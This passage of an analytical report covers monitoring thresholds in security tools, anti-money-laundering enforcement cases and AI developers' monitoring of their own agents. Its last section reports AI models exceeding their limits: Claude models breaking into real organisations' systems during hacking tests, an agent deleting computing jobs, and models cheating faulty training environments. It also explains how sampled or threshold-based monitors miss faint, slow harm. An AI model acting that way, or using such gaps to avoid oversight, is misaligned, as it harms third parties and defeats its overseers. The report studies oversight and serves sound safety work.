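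Long and Evans reported that maintainers took a median of only 114.5 hours to reverse a change to a Sigma rule. The figure excludes changes that stayed in place.

Exclusions might matter most on a rule that is the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that 63 (89%) of the 71 exclusions on such rules were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules that overlapped with others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). Maintainers do not appear to revisit the more important exclusions sooner, but this is weak evidence that importance makes no difference, because with only eight removals among the 71, the true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 21%.

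Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an excluded event never raises one. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Exclusions could also have lasted partly because maintenance declined. Maintainers added 58% of the exclusions between October 2021 and January 2023, and Long and Evans found that revisions of Sigma rules peaked around 2022 and then declined sharply.

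### How far the exclusion study can be trusted

One of the researchers checked the test by labelling 120 revisions by hand. He confirmed 48 of the 58 detected narrowings that he could judge, a precision of 0.83. At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 detected narrowings were real. That is still 4.5 times the number of withdrawals, even if all 304 of those were real.

The recall of 0.91, the estimated share of real narrowings that the test found, is much less certain. By far the largest group of revisions, 5,861, showed no change in exclusions. The researcher could judge 13 revisions from this group and found no narrowing among them. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would mean around 1,200 missed narrowings and a recall of about one half. Exclusions would then be more common than the study reports. The check also depended on one person's judgement,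 and he could not decide 27 of the 120 cases.

A public collection of rules differs from one company's settings. Sigma's maintainers respond to false alarms from many environments, so an organisation that adopts their rules also gets exclusions for software it may never have used. It can delete those exclusions or add its own, but the study has no data on either. An audit therefore has to start from the rules an organisation actually runs.

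The study does not show how much harm the exclusions hide. Of the values that named a file or folder, 33% were protected system locations, where a program needs special privileges to place a file. Excluding those probably adds little risk. An ordinary program could match 64% of the values, but whether that leaves a serious gap depends on the organisation's other defences.

### Rules that examine one record at a time

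The Sigma rules in the study are memoryless monitors, since each one checks a single record at a time. A rule doesn't need memory when one step is suspicious enough by itself. For example, the scheduled-task rule would raise an alarm whether a person deleted one protected task a year or ten in a minute, unless an exclusion applied.

The same property is a serious weakness when each step is something people are allowed to do. Suppose an employee opens five more customer files a day than the job requires, which adds up to 1,000 files over 200 working days. No single record differs from ordinary work, so no rule of this kind can separate the harmful ones, even with every exclusion removed.

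Exclusions can still weaken a stateful monitor that depends on such rules. Many operations centres combine alerts from several tools in one system, and some of the analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews trusted the combined alarms more than those from a single tool. A system that adds up alerts misses excluded events, unless it also reads the original logs. In August 2024, Sigma introduced correlation rules, which can connect several records, but the exclusion study does not measure how widely organisations use them.

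### How long intruders stay undetected

Dwell time is the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. The median was 14 days for intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median is still far below the 146 days that SecurityWeek reports for 2015. Some intruders stay much longer. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access, averaged 393 days.

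Other records show much shorter times. In *SherAgent*, most attacks ended within four hours, but a few lasted up to a month. At the supercomputing centre, the team discovered 66% of attacks on the day they began, but could establish a starting time for only 54% of the 227 attacks in its 20 years of reports. *SherAgent* studied attacks that had raised alerts, while Mandiant sees intrusions serious enough for someone to call in investigators, so neither gives a typical figure for all intrusions.

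Long dwell times show that slow threats exist, but not that alert thresholds caused monitors to miss them. Many of the longest intrusions in Mandiant's cases involved routers and similar devices that cannot run standard monitoring software, so there may have been no score to compare with a threshold. A worker with a false identity mostly does the job with access the employer granted, and may leave little unusual activity to score. Many organisations also delete logs after 90 days, and Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that this leaves them unable to establish how a long intrusion began. If an intrusion was found after 393 days, the records of the break-in would have been deleted about ten months earlier.

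Dwell time also depends on who reveals the intrusion. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time, usually to demand payment, so dwell time in these cases partly reflects when they chose to do it.

Median dwell time can change without any change in monitoring. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of espionage and North Korean worker cases it handled. Better monitoring could even raise the median for a while by uncovering old intrusions, because undetected intrusions have no recorded dwell time.

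Sometimes a monitor raises an alarm and nobody acts on it. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, described an intrusion at a federal agency that had not continuously reviewed the alerts from its monitoring software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals* reports that the intruders went undetected for three weeks, although an alert on 15 July could have allowed the agency to contain them quickly. One of the agency's web servers had no monitoring software.

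The alert had already crossed the software's threshold, so that threshold did not cause the delay. Limited review capacity might have caused it by raising the effective threshold. To find out, investigators would need to know how the agency ranked its alerts and how far down the list its staff got. For an intrusion that raised no alert, they would need the scores of the intruder's actions, the threshold at the time, and the number of extra false alarms a lower threshold would have caused. Dwell-time statistics include none of this information.

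## Enforcement cases from bank transaction monitoring

Enforcement cases can show how a bank set its alert thresholds and what activity fell below them, because US authorities can obtain its internal memos and make it re-examine old transactions. One of the most detailed records concerns U.S. Bank, which limited its alerts to the number its investigators could handle.

### How a transaction leads to a report

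Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks have to look for signs of money laundering and other crimes. A bank generally has to file a suspicious activity report on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that they involve illegal funds, have no apparent lawful purpose or are designed to evade the Act's other rules. It normally has to file within 30 days of detecting the activity. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and law enforcement agencies can use it to start or extend an investigation. Because each report records a suspicion, the number of reports is not a count of crimes.

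Banks use software to choose which accounts their investigators examine. U.S. Bank had two kinds of monitor, according to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2018). One, called Security Blanket, scored events by risk, added up each account's scores every month and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. The other was a set of 22 rules called Queries, each looking for a particular sign of suspicious activity. An investigator reviewed each alert and decided whether the bank should file a report. Because Security Blanket added up scores, it was a stateful monitor, at least within each month.

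A bank can set its alert thresholds based on the activity it monitors or on the number of investigators it has. In the first approach, known as risk-based tuning, the bank reviews cases on both sides of a proposed threshold, sets the threshold where little activity below it would merit a report, and hires enough investigators to handle the resulting alerts. Regulators accept this approach and expect banks to test their thresholds and document the reasons for them. U.S. Bank took the second approach and adjusted its thresholds until its existing staff could handle the alerts.

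### Alert limits at U.S. Bank

In 2018 U.S. Bank's parent company accepted a Justice Department statement of facts, and in return the department deferred criminal charges. U.S. Bank was the fifth-largest bank in the country. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators working on money laundering.

From 2004, on the software vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts each month. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. When the number of alerts is fixed, the score an account needs to raise an alert is higher in months with more suspicious activity.

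Staff usually justified the cuts by saying they freed investigators to work on the Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That could be a sensible way to divide a shared review budget, but the bank also capped the six Queries that typically produced the most alerts. For several Queries about wire transfers, staff picked which alerts to investigate. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers triggered wire alerts (some may have been counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

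Managers knew that staffing determined the limits. In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme told the chief compliance officer that the bank expected to file 47% more suspicious activity reports than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff. In 2010 employees proposed reviewing customers named in subpoenas and other legal demands, which would have added about 340 alerts a month. The same officer replied that this was not practical until the bank had the staff to handle the alerts.

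An officer who joined in 2012 ordered the bank to end the Security Blanket cap. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts, and the monthly total ranged from 380 to 610. The thresholds no longer changed with the amount of suspicious activity, but they still reflected the old staffing limit. A regulator who checks only whether a bank has a formal cap could therefore miss the problem.

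### What lay below the limits

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank did below-threshold testing, in which investigators reviewed a sample of cases just under the alert thresholds. In 2014, after senior managers learned of the caps, the bank hired a consultant to examine similar cases.

| Reviewer and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank, up to October 2009 | 47 items less than 10% below the threshold | 17 led to a report (36%) |
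| U.S. Bank, year to November 2011 | Alerts just below the limits of four Queries | 30% to 80% led to a report |
| Consultant, 2014 | 68 accounts below the Query limits in 2013 | 26 had activity the consultant could not explain (38%) |
| Consultant, 2014 | 97 accounts below the Security Blanket threshold | 21 had activity the consultant could not explain (22%) |

The bank's memo on the first test gave the result as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* reports that the bank's tests regularly found that more than 25%, and as much as 80%, of the sampled transactions should have led to a report. These rates apply only to cases close to the limit, where reportable activity is likely to be most common.

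Staff who tuned the monitors wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had too few investigators to review the extra alerts. In about April 2012 it ended the tests instead. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers found by testing would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but a small internal analysis had found that fewer than half did. The analysis also left out the delay before investigators would review those who did. The bank later admitted that it ended the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity it lacked the resources to deal with.

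In October 2015 the bank agreed with its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), to re-examine old transactions. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) shows that the bank examined several six-month periods, each chosen for a particular weakness in its monitoring, though officials often describe the period as six months.

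| Subject of the look-back | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps, between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | More than $220 million |
| Queries, September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | More than $90 million |
| Western Union transfers | 431 | More than $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash services | 162 | More than $380 million |

FinCEN attributes the first two groups, or 72% of the reports, to the suppression of alerts. The second group comes from more than a year after the bank lifted its caps, so the 987 reports in the first group are a safer measure of what the bank missed because of them. Some of those 987 reports, however, resulted from extending the Queries to new activity.

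Of the look-back's alerts, 9% led to a report, far below the rates in the bank's own tests. The two results are compatible because the look-back was not limited to cases just under the old thresholds and also covered other weaknesses. The share of useful alerts should fall as a bank lowers its threshold further.

The consultant also estimated that raising the Security Blanket limit from 500 to 1,000 alerts a month would have produced 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008, or 17 a month. The higher limit would have added at most 500 reviews a month, so about 3.4% of the additional alerts would have led to a report if the limit had been 500 throughout. The extra investigators might have found more by working on the capped Queries.

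### What the case proves

U.S. Bank admitted that it had based its alert limits on staffing, and its own tests showed that it was missing reportable activity as a result. Managers had evidence of the problem for years and chose to stop collecting it. The case is strong evidence that review capacity can determine a bank's alert threshold, and that a threshold set this way can cause the bank to miss serious cases.

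The test results are much weaker evidence about slow threats. The accounts just below a limit of 500 alerts still had some of the highest scores in the bank. If a bank monitored 1,000,000 accounts whose scores followed a normal curve, doubling the alerts from 500 to 1,000 would lower the threshold only from 3.29 to 3.09 standard deviations, so the newly flagged accounts would all still look extremely unusual. The results therefore provide little evidence about harm that raises a score by 0.1 or even 1 standard deviation.

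The bank's 90-day rule is more relevant to persistent harm. After a Query raised an alert on an account, no Query would raise another on it for 90 days, even if the activity became more suspicious or the investigator had dismissed the first alert. The consultant estimated that in 2013 this exclusion suppressed as many as 6,000 useful alerts from just three Queries, and FinCEN gives a figure of about 6,888. Some of these were probably repeat alerts on customers the bank had already reported, so the number of missed customers may be much smaller.

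These documents do not describe any customer adjusting their behaviour to the alert limits. Doing so would have been difficult because the bank kept its thresholds secret and the score needed for an alert varied with other customers' activity. A launderer could still have benefited from the limits without knowing about them.

Some of the bank's failures were unrelated to its thresholds. In 2012 it handled 1.1 million Western Union transfers but did not run the ones for non-customers, about half the total, through its monitoring system. Another failure involved Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal lending business and moved much of its revenue of more than $2 billion through the bank. In 2011 his brother's account raised an alert, and an analyst asked a branch for an explanation. An employee there hesitated to contact such a valuable customer, and the analyst closed the alert without a report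 as the 30-day deadline approached.

The penalties covered these failures as well as the caps, so the amounts cannot be attributed to the caps alone. Fines and forfeitures came to more than $613 million, as Bethencourt reports in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*. They included a $453 million forfeiture, $75 million for the OCC and $70 million for FinCEN. In March 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at the bank, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him the monitoring system was inadequate because of the caps, and he had received the memos about overstretched staff.

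### Structuring and the cash-reporting limit

The evidence that people adapt to a limit is much better in cash reporting. Banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 whether or not they look suspicious. This limit is public, and some people split their cash into smaller amounts to stay under it, which is called structuring. *Ratzlaf v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1994, concerned a gambler who brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay a debt. After learning that casinos and banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, he bought cashier's cheques for less than that, each from a different bank.

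Aggregation rules are one response. A bank must add up a person's cash transactions over a business day and file a report if the total exceeds $10,000, so three $4,000 deposits on the same day require a report. The rule works like a stateful monitor with a memory of one day. It cannot connect deposits made on different days, or at banks that do not share records.

Congress filled part of this gap in 1986 by making structuring a crime, even when the money comes from a legal source. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the gambler's conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later that year. Prosecutors still have to show that a person split the transactions to avoid a report, so a shop that regularly deposits $8,000 because that is what it earns is not guilty of structuring.

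Banks also have to file a suspicious activity report when they suspect structuring, which gives them a reason to look for patterns across many days. Because each deposit is below the limit, a bank has to detect the pattern with its own monitor and then have someone review it. Structuring alerts therefore compete with other alerts for the same investigators. The late reports from U.S. Bank's look-back included cases of structuring, so the bank's weak monitoring had also weakened this second safeguard.

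Structuring shows that people will adapt to a published limit that stays the same for years. A hidden alert threshold is harder to adapt to because suspicious activity reports are confidential, so customers do not normally learn that they have triggered one. The theoretical attacker who knows the false-alarm rate is more like someone evading the cash-reporting rule than like a typical U.S. Bank customer.

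### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank kept its costs down by leaving most transactions out of its automated monitoring. Its executives followed a "flat cost paradigm", expecting budgets not to grow. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate monitoring programme, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* Its settlements with four agencies totalled $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024).

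From January 2018 to April 2024, the monitor did not examine 92% of the bank's transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, so no threshold could have produced an alert on them. They included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, a network for payments such as wages and bills.

The unmonitored transactions made up 74% of the total value, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*. These percentages and the count of 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions imply an average of about $1,250 for an unmonitored transaction and $5,100 for a monitored one. The gap therefore fell more heavily on small transactions, which would make it harder to detect schemes that spread harm over many payments. The figures do not show how many of the unmonitored transactions were part of such a scheme.

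Da Ying Sze, the best-known launderer in the case, did not need to keep his transactions small. According to FinCEN, he moved more than $400 million through the bank from 2017 to 2021, mostly in large amounts of cash that he often carried into branches in bags. The bank filed more than 500 cash reports on his transactions, averaging roughly $800,000 each, without naming him. The $10,000 limit triggered the reports as intended, but they lacked the name that investigators needed to connect them.

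Limited capacity did affect the alerts that TD Bank's monitor raised. FinCEN found that the bank had let large backlogs of potentially suspicious activity build up, and JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN* links the bank's problems to insufficient staffing and flat spending. A backlog delays action on alerts even though the threshold stays the same.

Some criminals may have chosen TD Bank because its controls were weak. The acting head of the OCC (2024) said the bank's failures had "attracted illicit actors". Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, and five employees helped one of them. Choosing a poorly monitored bank is a form of adaptation, but it takes much less knowledge than staying just below an alert threshold.

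### Payment cards and automated closures

In October 2026 the OCC fined American Express National Bank $350 million. *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026) reports that the regulator found the bank had inadequate resources and had failed to properly identify and report about $13 billion of suspected money laundering over the previous decade. The bank had focused its risk assessment on its small deposit business and paid too little attention to its much larger card business. Bureaucracy Times' *American Express Hit With $350 Million Penalty After Regulators Identify $13 Billion* (2026) reports that the order requires the bank to improve how it prioritises and suppresses alerts. The OCC has not said how much of the $13 billion fell below an alert threshold.

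Card fraud, in which someone spends a cardholder's money without permission, is different from laundering money through cards. Fraud teams also have limited time to review alerts, but an issuer can decline a payment automatically or ask the cardholder to confirm it, so its false-alarm budget depends partly on how many interrupted purchases customers will tolerate. Cardholders also report some of the fraud that the monitor misses, which gives issuers an estimate of their misses that laundering teams lack. Small charges are the exception, because cardholders may overlook them too. The link between review capacity and alert thresholds is less well documented for card fraud than for laundering, because none of these enforcement cases shows how many fraud alerts an issuer can review or how that affects its threshold.

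Software can also limit how many alerts people review by closing some automatically. In May 2026 the OCC took action against Community Federal Savings Bank, a New York bank whose payment business had grown quickly. The bank must hire a consultant to re-examine transactions that its automated system had closed, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. Automatic closure works like a second threshold, and the bank has to test what it screens out just as it would test what falls below the first.

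### The banks' side and the rules in 2026

Banks reasonably complain that most alerts turn up nothing to report. Even in the look-back that regulators used as evidence against U.S. Bank, investigators reviewed about 11 alerts for every report they filed. By 2018 U.S. Bank had spent more than $200 million on improving its anti-money-laundering programme and had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. In June 2026 members of Congress wrote to FinCEN that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost the financial sector an estimated $59 billion a year (Orrick, 2026). They argued that current enforcement encourages banks to protect themselves from liability instead of looking for real risks.

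A low share of useful alerts is normal when crime is rare, as Axelsson's arithmetic predicts, and does not by itself show that a threshold is too low. The cases near the threshold are better evidence of whether it should move. If a third of them merit a report, as in U.S. Bank's 2009 test, the bank has a strong reason to lower the threshold. If almost none do, it could reasonably raise the threshold and move investigators elsewhere. Regulators object when banks ignore such evidence in setting limits, and FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered caps based on staffing reckless.

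US regulators are trying to reduce the burden. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that banks direct more attention to higher-risk customers and activities. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly established a programme, regulators could bring certain actions only for the most serious failures in running it (FinCEN, 2026). The OCC and two other agencies made matching proposals, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. All were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The Federal Reserve's version would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. A staffing cap that lasted at least five years would probably still qualify, but regulators might be less likely to act on a smaller gap or one that a bank could defend as a choice about risk.

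A Senate bill would raise the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000 and the main threshold for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). FinCEN's director said in July 2026 that Treasury officials might raise the thresholds on their own, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026).

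Higher limits would free staff from routine reports, but they would also affect how easily banks can recognise structuring. Depositing $90,000 at one bank without a cash report now takes at least nine business days. With a $30,000 limit, it would take three. A monitor would have fewer deposits to analyse, although each would be larger and more unusual for most customers.

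## AI developers' reports on their own monitoring

The evidence about U.S. Bank became public because the authorities could demand the bank's records, but most of the evidence about live monitoring at AI companies comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish. These companies monitor customers for misuse of their models, and they monitor the AI agents their own staff use for harmful actions that nobody asked for.

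### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. Another OpenAI model reads the record of each task and rates how serious any misbehaviour is. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor examined tens of millions of these records in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious behaviour such as sustained scheming.

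A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read. If the monitor examined 20 million records, it raised a moderate alert on about 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%. This alert rate equals the false positive rate that 50 daily reviews allowed in the opening example. The monitor's false positive rate was lower, because many of its alerts correctly flagged staff who were deliberately testing the system.

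These figures include no estimate of how much the monitor missed. The closest OpenAI came was to report that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as some they had not reported. This is reassuring about behaviour that people notice, but employees are least likely to report subtle cases, which a monitor is also most likely to miss. The strength of this evidence also depends on how many reports there were. If employees had made 20 reports, a monitor that missed 14% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all.

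By July, OpenAI had found that judging each action separately was not enough for agents that work for hours or days. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. After one such model behaved in ways its tests had not covered, OpenAI paused internal use of it and built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the agent and ask the user to take a look.

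With this arrangement, the false-alarm budget depends on how many interruptions users will tolerate. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. OpenAI says this has not weakened the safeguards. Achieving both would require more accurate scores, not just a higher threshold.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity. Because OpenAI chose tasks with misbehaviour it already knew about, the test provides little evidence about how well the safeguards catch misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

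### Anthropic's samples

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, summarises how Anthropic monitors its internal traffic. Automated monitors reviewed some of this traffic in full and other parts only in small samples. A second stage filtered out false positives and passed about 50 cases a week to researchers for manual review.

If each case took 10 to 20 minutes, as a serious security alert does in an operations centre, one person would need 8 to 17 hours a week to review 50 cases. The record of an agent that worked all day could take much longer to read. If 50 is a cap rather than the number of cases that usually pass the filter, the effective threshold would rise in busy weeks, as it did at U.S. Bank.

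Sampling limits detection in a different way from a threshold, because the monitor never reads most transcripts. If a monitor reads 1 transcript in 100 and flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads, it detects only 0.9% of all harmful transcripts. Even a perfect monitor could detect no more than 1%. Harm is easier to find when it is repeated and each instance is obvious. If an agent did the same obviously harmful thing in 100 transcripts, the monitor would have about a 60% chance of flagging at least one.

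Harm that is faint in every transcript is much harder to find in a sample. In the earlier example, 3,000 events each had a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, and a test on the sum of all the scores detected the attack about 94% of the time. A 1% sample would contain about 30 of those events, with a combined shift of 0.55 standard deviations, so the same test would detect the attack about 0.04% of the time.

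Full coverage has a drawback too, because a monitor that reads 100 times as many transcripts raises 100 times as many false alarms at the same threshold. If reviewers can't handle more alarms than before, the threshold has to rise. The table uses the normal-curve model to compare the two approaches at the same number of false alarms.

| Upward shift of harmful scores (standard deviations) | Detected with a 1% sample and a threshold of 3.09 | Detected with full coverage and a threshold of 4.26 |
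|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.05% |

Reading everything is far better than reading a sample for detecting conspicuous harm, even with the higher threshold. For a shift of 1, reading everything detects about three times as much as reading a sample, but both detect almost nothing.

Some activity at Anthropic was not monitored at all. The risk report describes a case in which an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

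A larger gap affected the classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the traffic of about 50,000 contractors who rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a misapplied setting had disabled the blocking and the logging of flags. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had. The search flagged 62, excluding deliberate tests, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. The search also used a threshold, so it could have missed cases.

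### Two searches for the same kind of incident

The best-documented gap in coverage came to light in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports what it found in 141,006 test runs.

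In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during exercises. The models had been asked to break into a fictional target and told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. The earliest incident dated from April. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the access until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

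The search, which used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, had missed some. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff came across another set of tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. Anthropic reported in September that this scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic already knew about all four before the scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as how the company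 found them.

The scan is an extreme case of Axelsson's base-rate problem. The four incidents involved seven test runs, about 1 in every 69 million transcripts. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05% would have raised about 240,000 false alarms. Even the 9.2 million transcripts left after the first stage would have taken one person more than 700 working years to read at ten minutes each. Automated review made the search possible, but the result depends on how well Claude recognised incidents in the second stage. An incident also had to leave signs of internet access to reach that stage.

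*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its monitors had missed these incidents because of this limited coverage, not because a threshold was too high. The July search then missed the fourth incident because it did not include that incident's transcripts.

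False alarms did contribute indirectly. When Anthropic later ran the first three incidents through the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. The classifiers were not running during the incidents because Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests. They would flag too much legitimate work, and the tests are supposed to measure what a model can do without them.

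Anthropic also tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the same three incidents and concluded that it would have flagged two of them, so better coverage alone would not have caught all three. A classifier designed to block attempts to leave a test environment caught this behaviour reliably, but it was built after the incidents, with the benefit of hindsight.

None of the four incidents consisted of many small, ordinary-looking steps, as a slow threat would. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and some of the actions were conspicuous. If harm this visible could go unnoticed for months, a slow campaign in the same transcripts would have been at least as hard to find.

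### When flags outran the reviewers

Anthropic has described a clear case of limited review capacity from the training of its models. Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks in simulated environments. Some environments have faults that let the model earn the reward by cheating, which can teach it bad habits. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides what to do about each one.

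By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were building up faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process, whereas U.S. Bank had raised its threshold in a similar position. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them.

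Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer. These failures happened after the flags were raised, so counting flags would not have revealed them. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which will probably give the same reviewers more work per flag.

### Weighing what companies publish about themselves

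The admissions are the most credible parts of these reports. Anthropic had little to gain from disclosing that its first search was incomplete or that its reviewers had dismissed real problems. The reassuring statements are weaker evidence. No conversation triggered OpenAI's most serious alert, but this could mean either that nothing so serious happened or that the monitor missed it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. But he doubts the company's argument that monitoring would have exposed seriously misbehaving models, because Anthropic noticed the July incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review.

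Early accounts can also change. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values or judgement. In September, it withdrew part of that explanation, concluding that it had put too much weight on the models' stated beliefs and that the models had acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task. By then, the number of incidents had risen from three to four.

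A September 2026 threat report by Anthropic (2026) presents a selection of misuse cases from the previous nine months. Like the supercomputing centre's 11 attacks, these are only cases that someone found, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

Outside assessors can check some of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on non-public access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several, some of which the company has since fixed. Anthropic also agreed to an independent METR investigation of the hacking incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question. The first agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

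### Why Anthropic began keeping business data for 30 days

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against several organisations. Such a campaign can involve many requests that look like routine technical work. But many business customers had zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider discards each request after processing it, so any monitor of their requests had no record of earlier ones.

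On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days when such customers used its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two main reasons. Some people send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only when a classifier can examine many requests together. The rule didn't change consumer accounts, because Anthropic already retained their data.

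A third reason is that intruders can steal a customer's credentials and use them to attack that customer. According to the commentary on the risk report, Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests. This is some of the most direct evidence from live use that a stateful monitor finds harm that a memoryless one misses, and it agrees with the laboratory results of Brown and colleagues. But Anthropic has not reported how many false alarms came with the extra detection.

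The Stack quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who wrote that unusual activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour". Thirty days of data is enough for that, but short for the slowest campaigns. If an attack shifts one score a day by 0.2 standard deviations, the evidence adds up to 1.1 standard deviations in 30 days and 3.8 in a year. A monitor could keep a running score after deleting the text, as CUSUM does, but a reviewer would then have less evidence for deciding whether an alarm was real.

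### The privacy dispute

Many of the affected customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data with Anthropic would conflict with privacy rules, including the European Union's data protection regulation. When another company starts holding their sensitive data, organizations may also have to notify clients, rewrite contracts and arrange audits. Some rules limit who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, so review by Anthropic's staff could be a problem even if the data never leaked.

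Anthropic originally replied that it would limit access. By default, none of its staff could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they could not alter recorded every access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. These limits reduced the risk of misuse by staff but did not help customers whose obligations barred them from sharing the data at all.

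OpenAI took up that objection in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that data retention by the provider conflicts with many organisations' security duties and with their promises to the people they serve. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' policies. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but they differed over who should hold the data.

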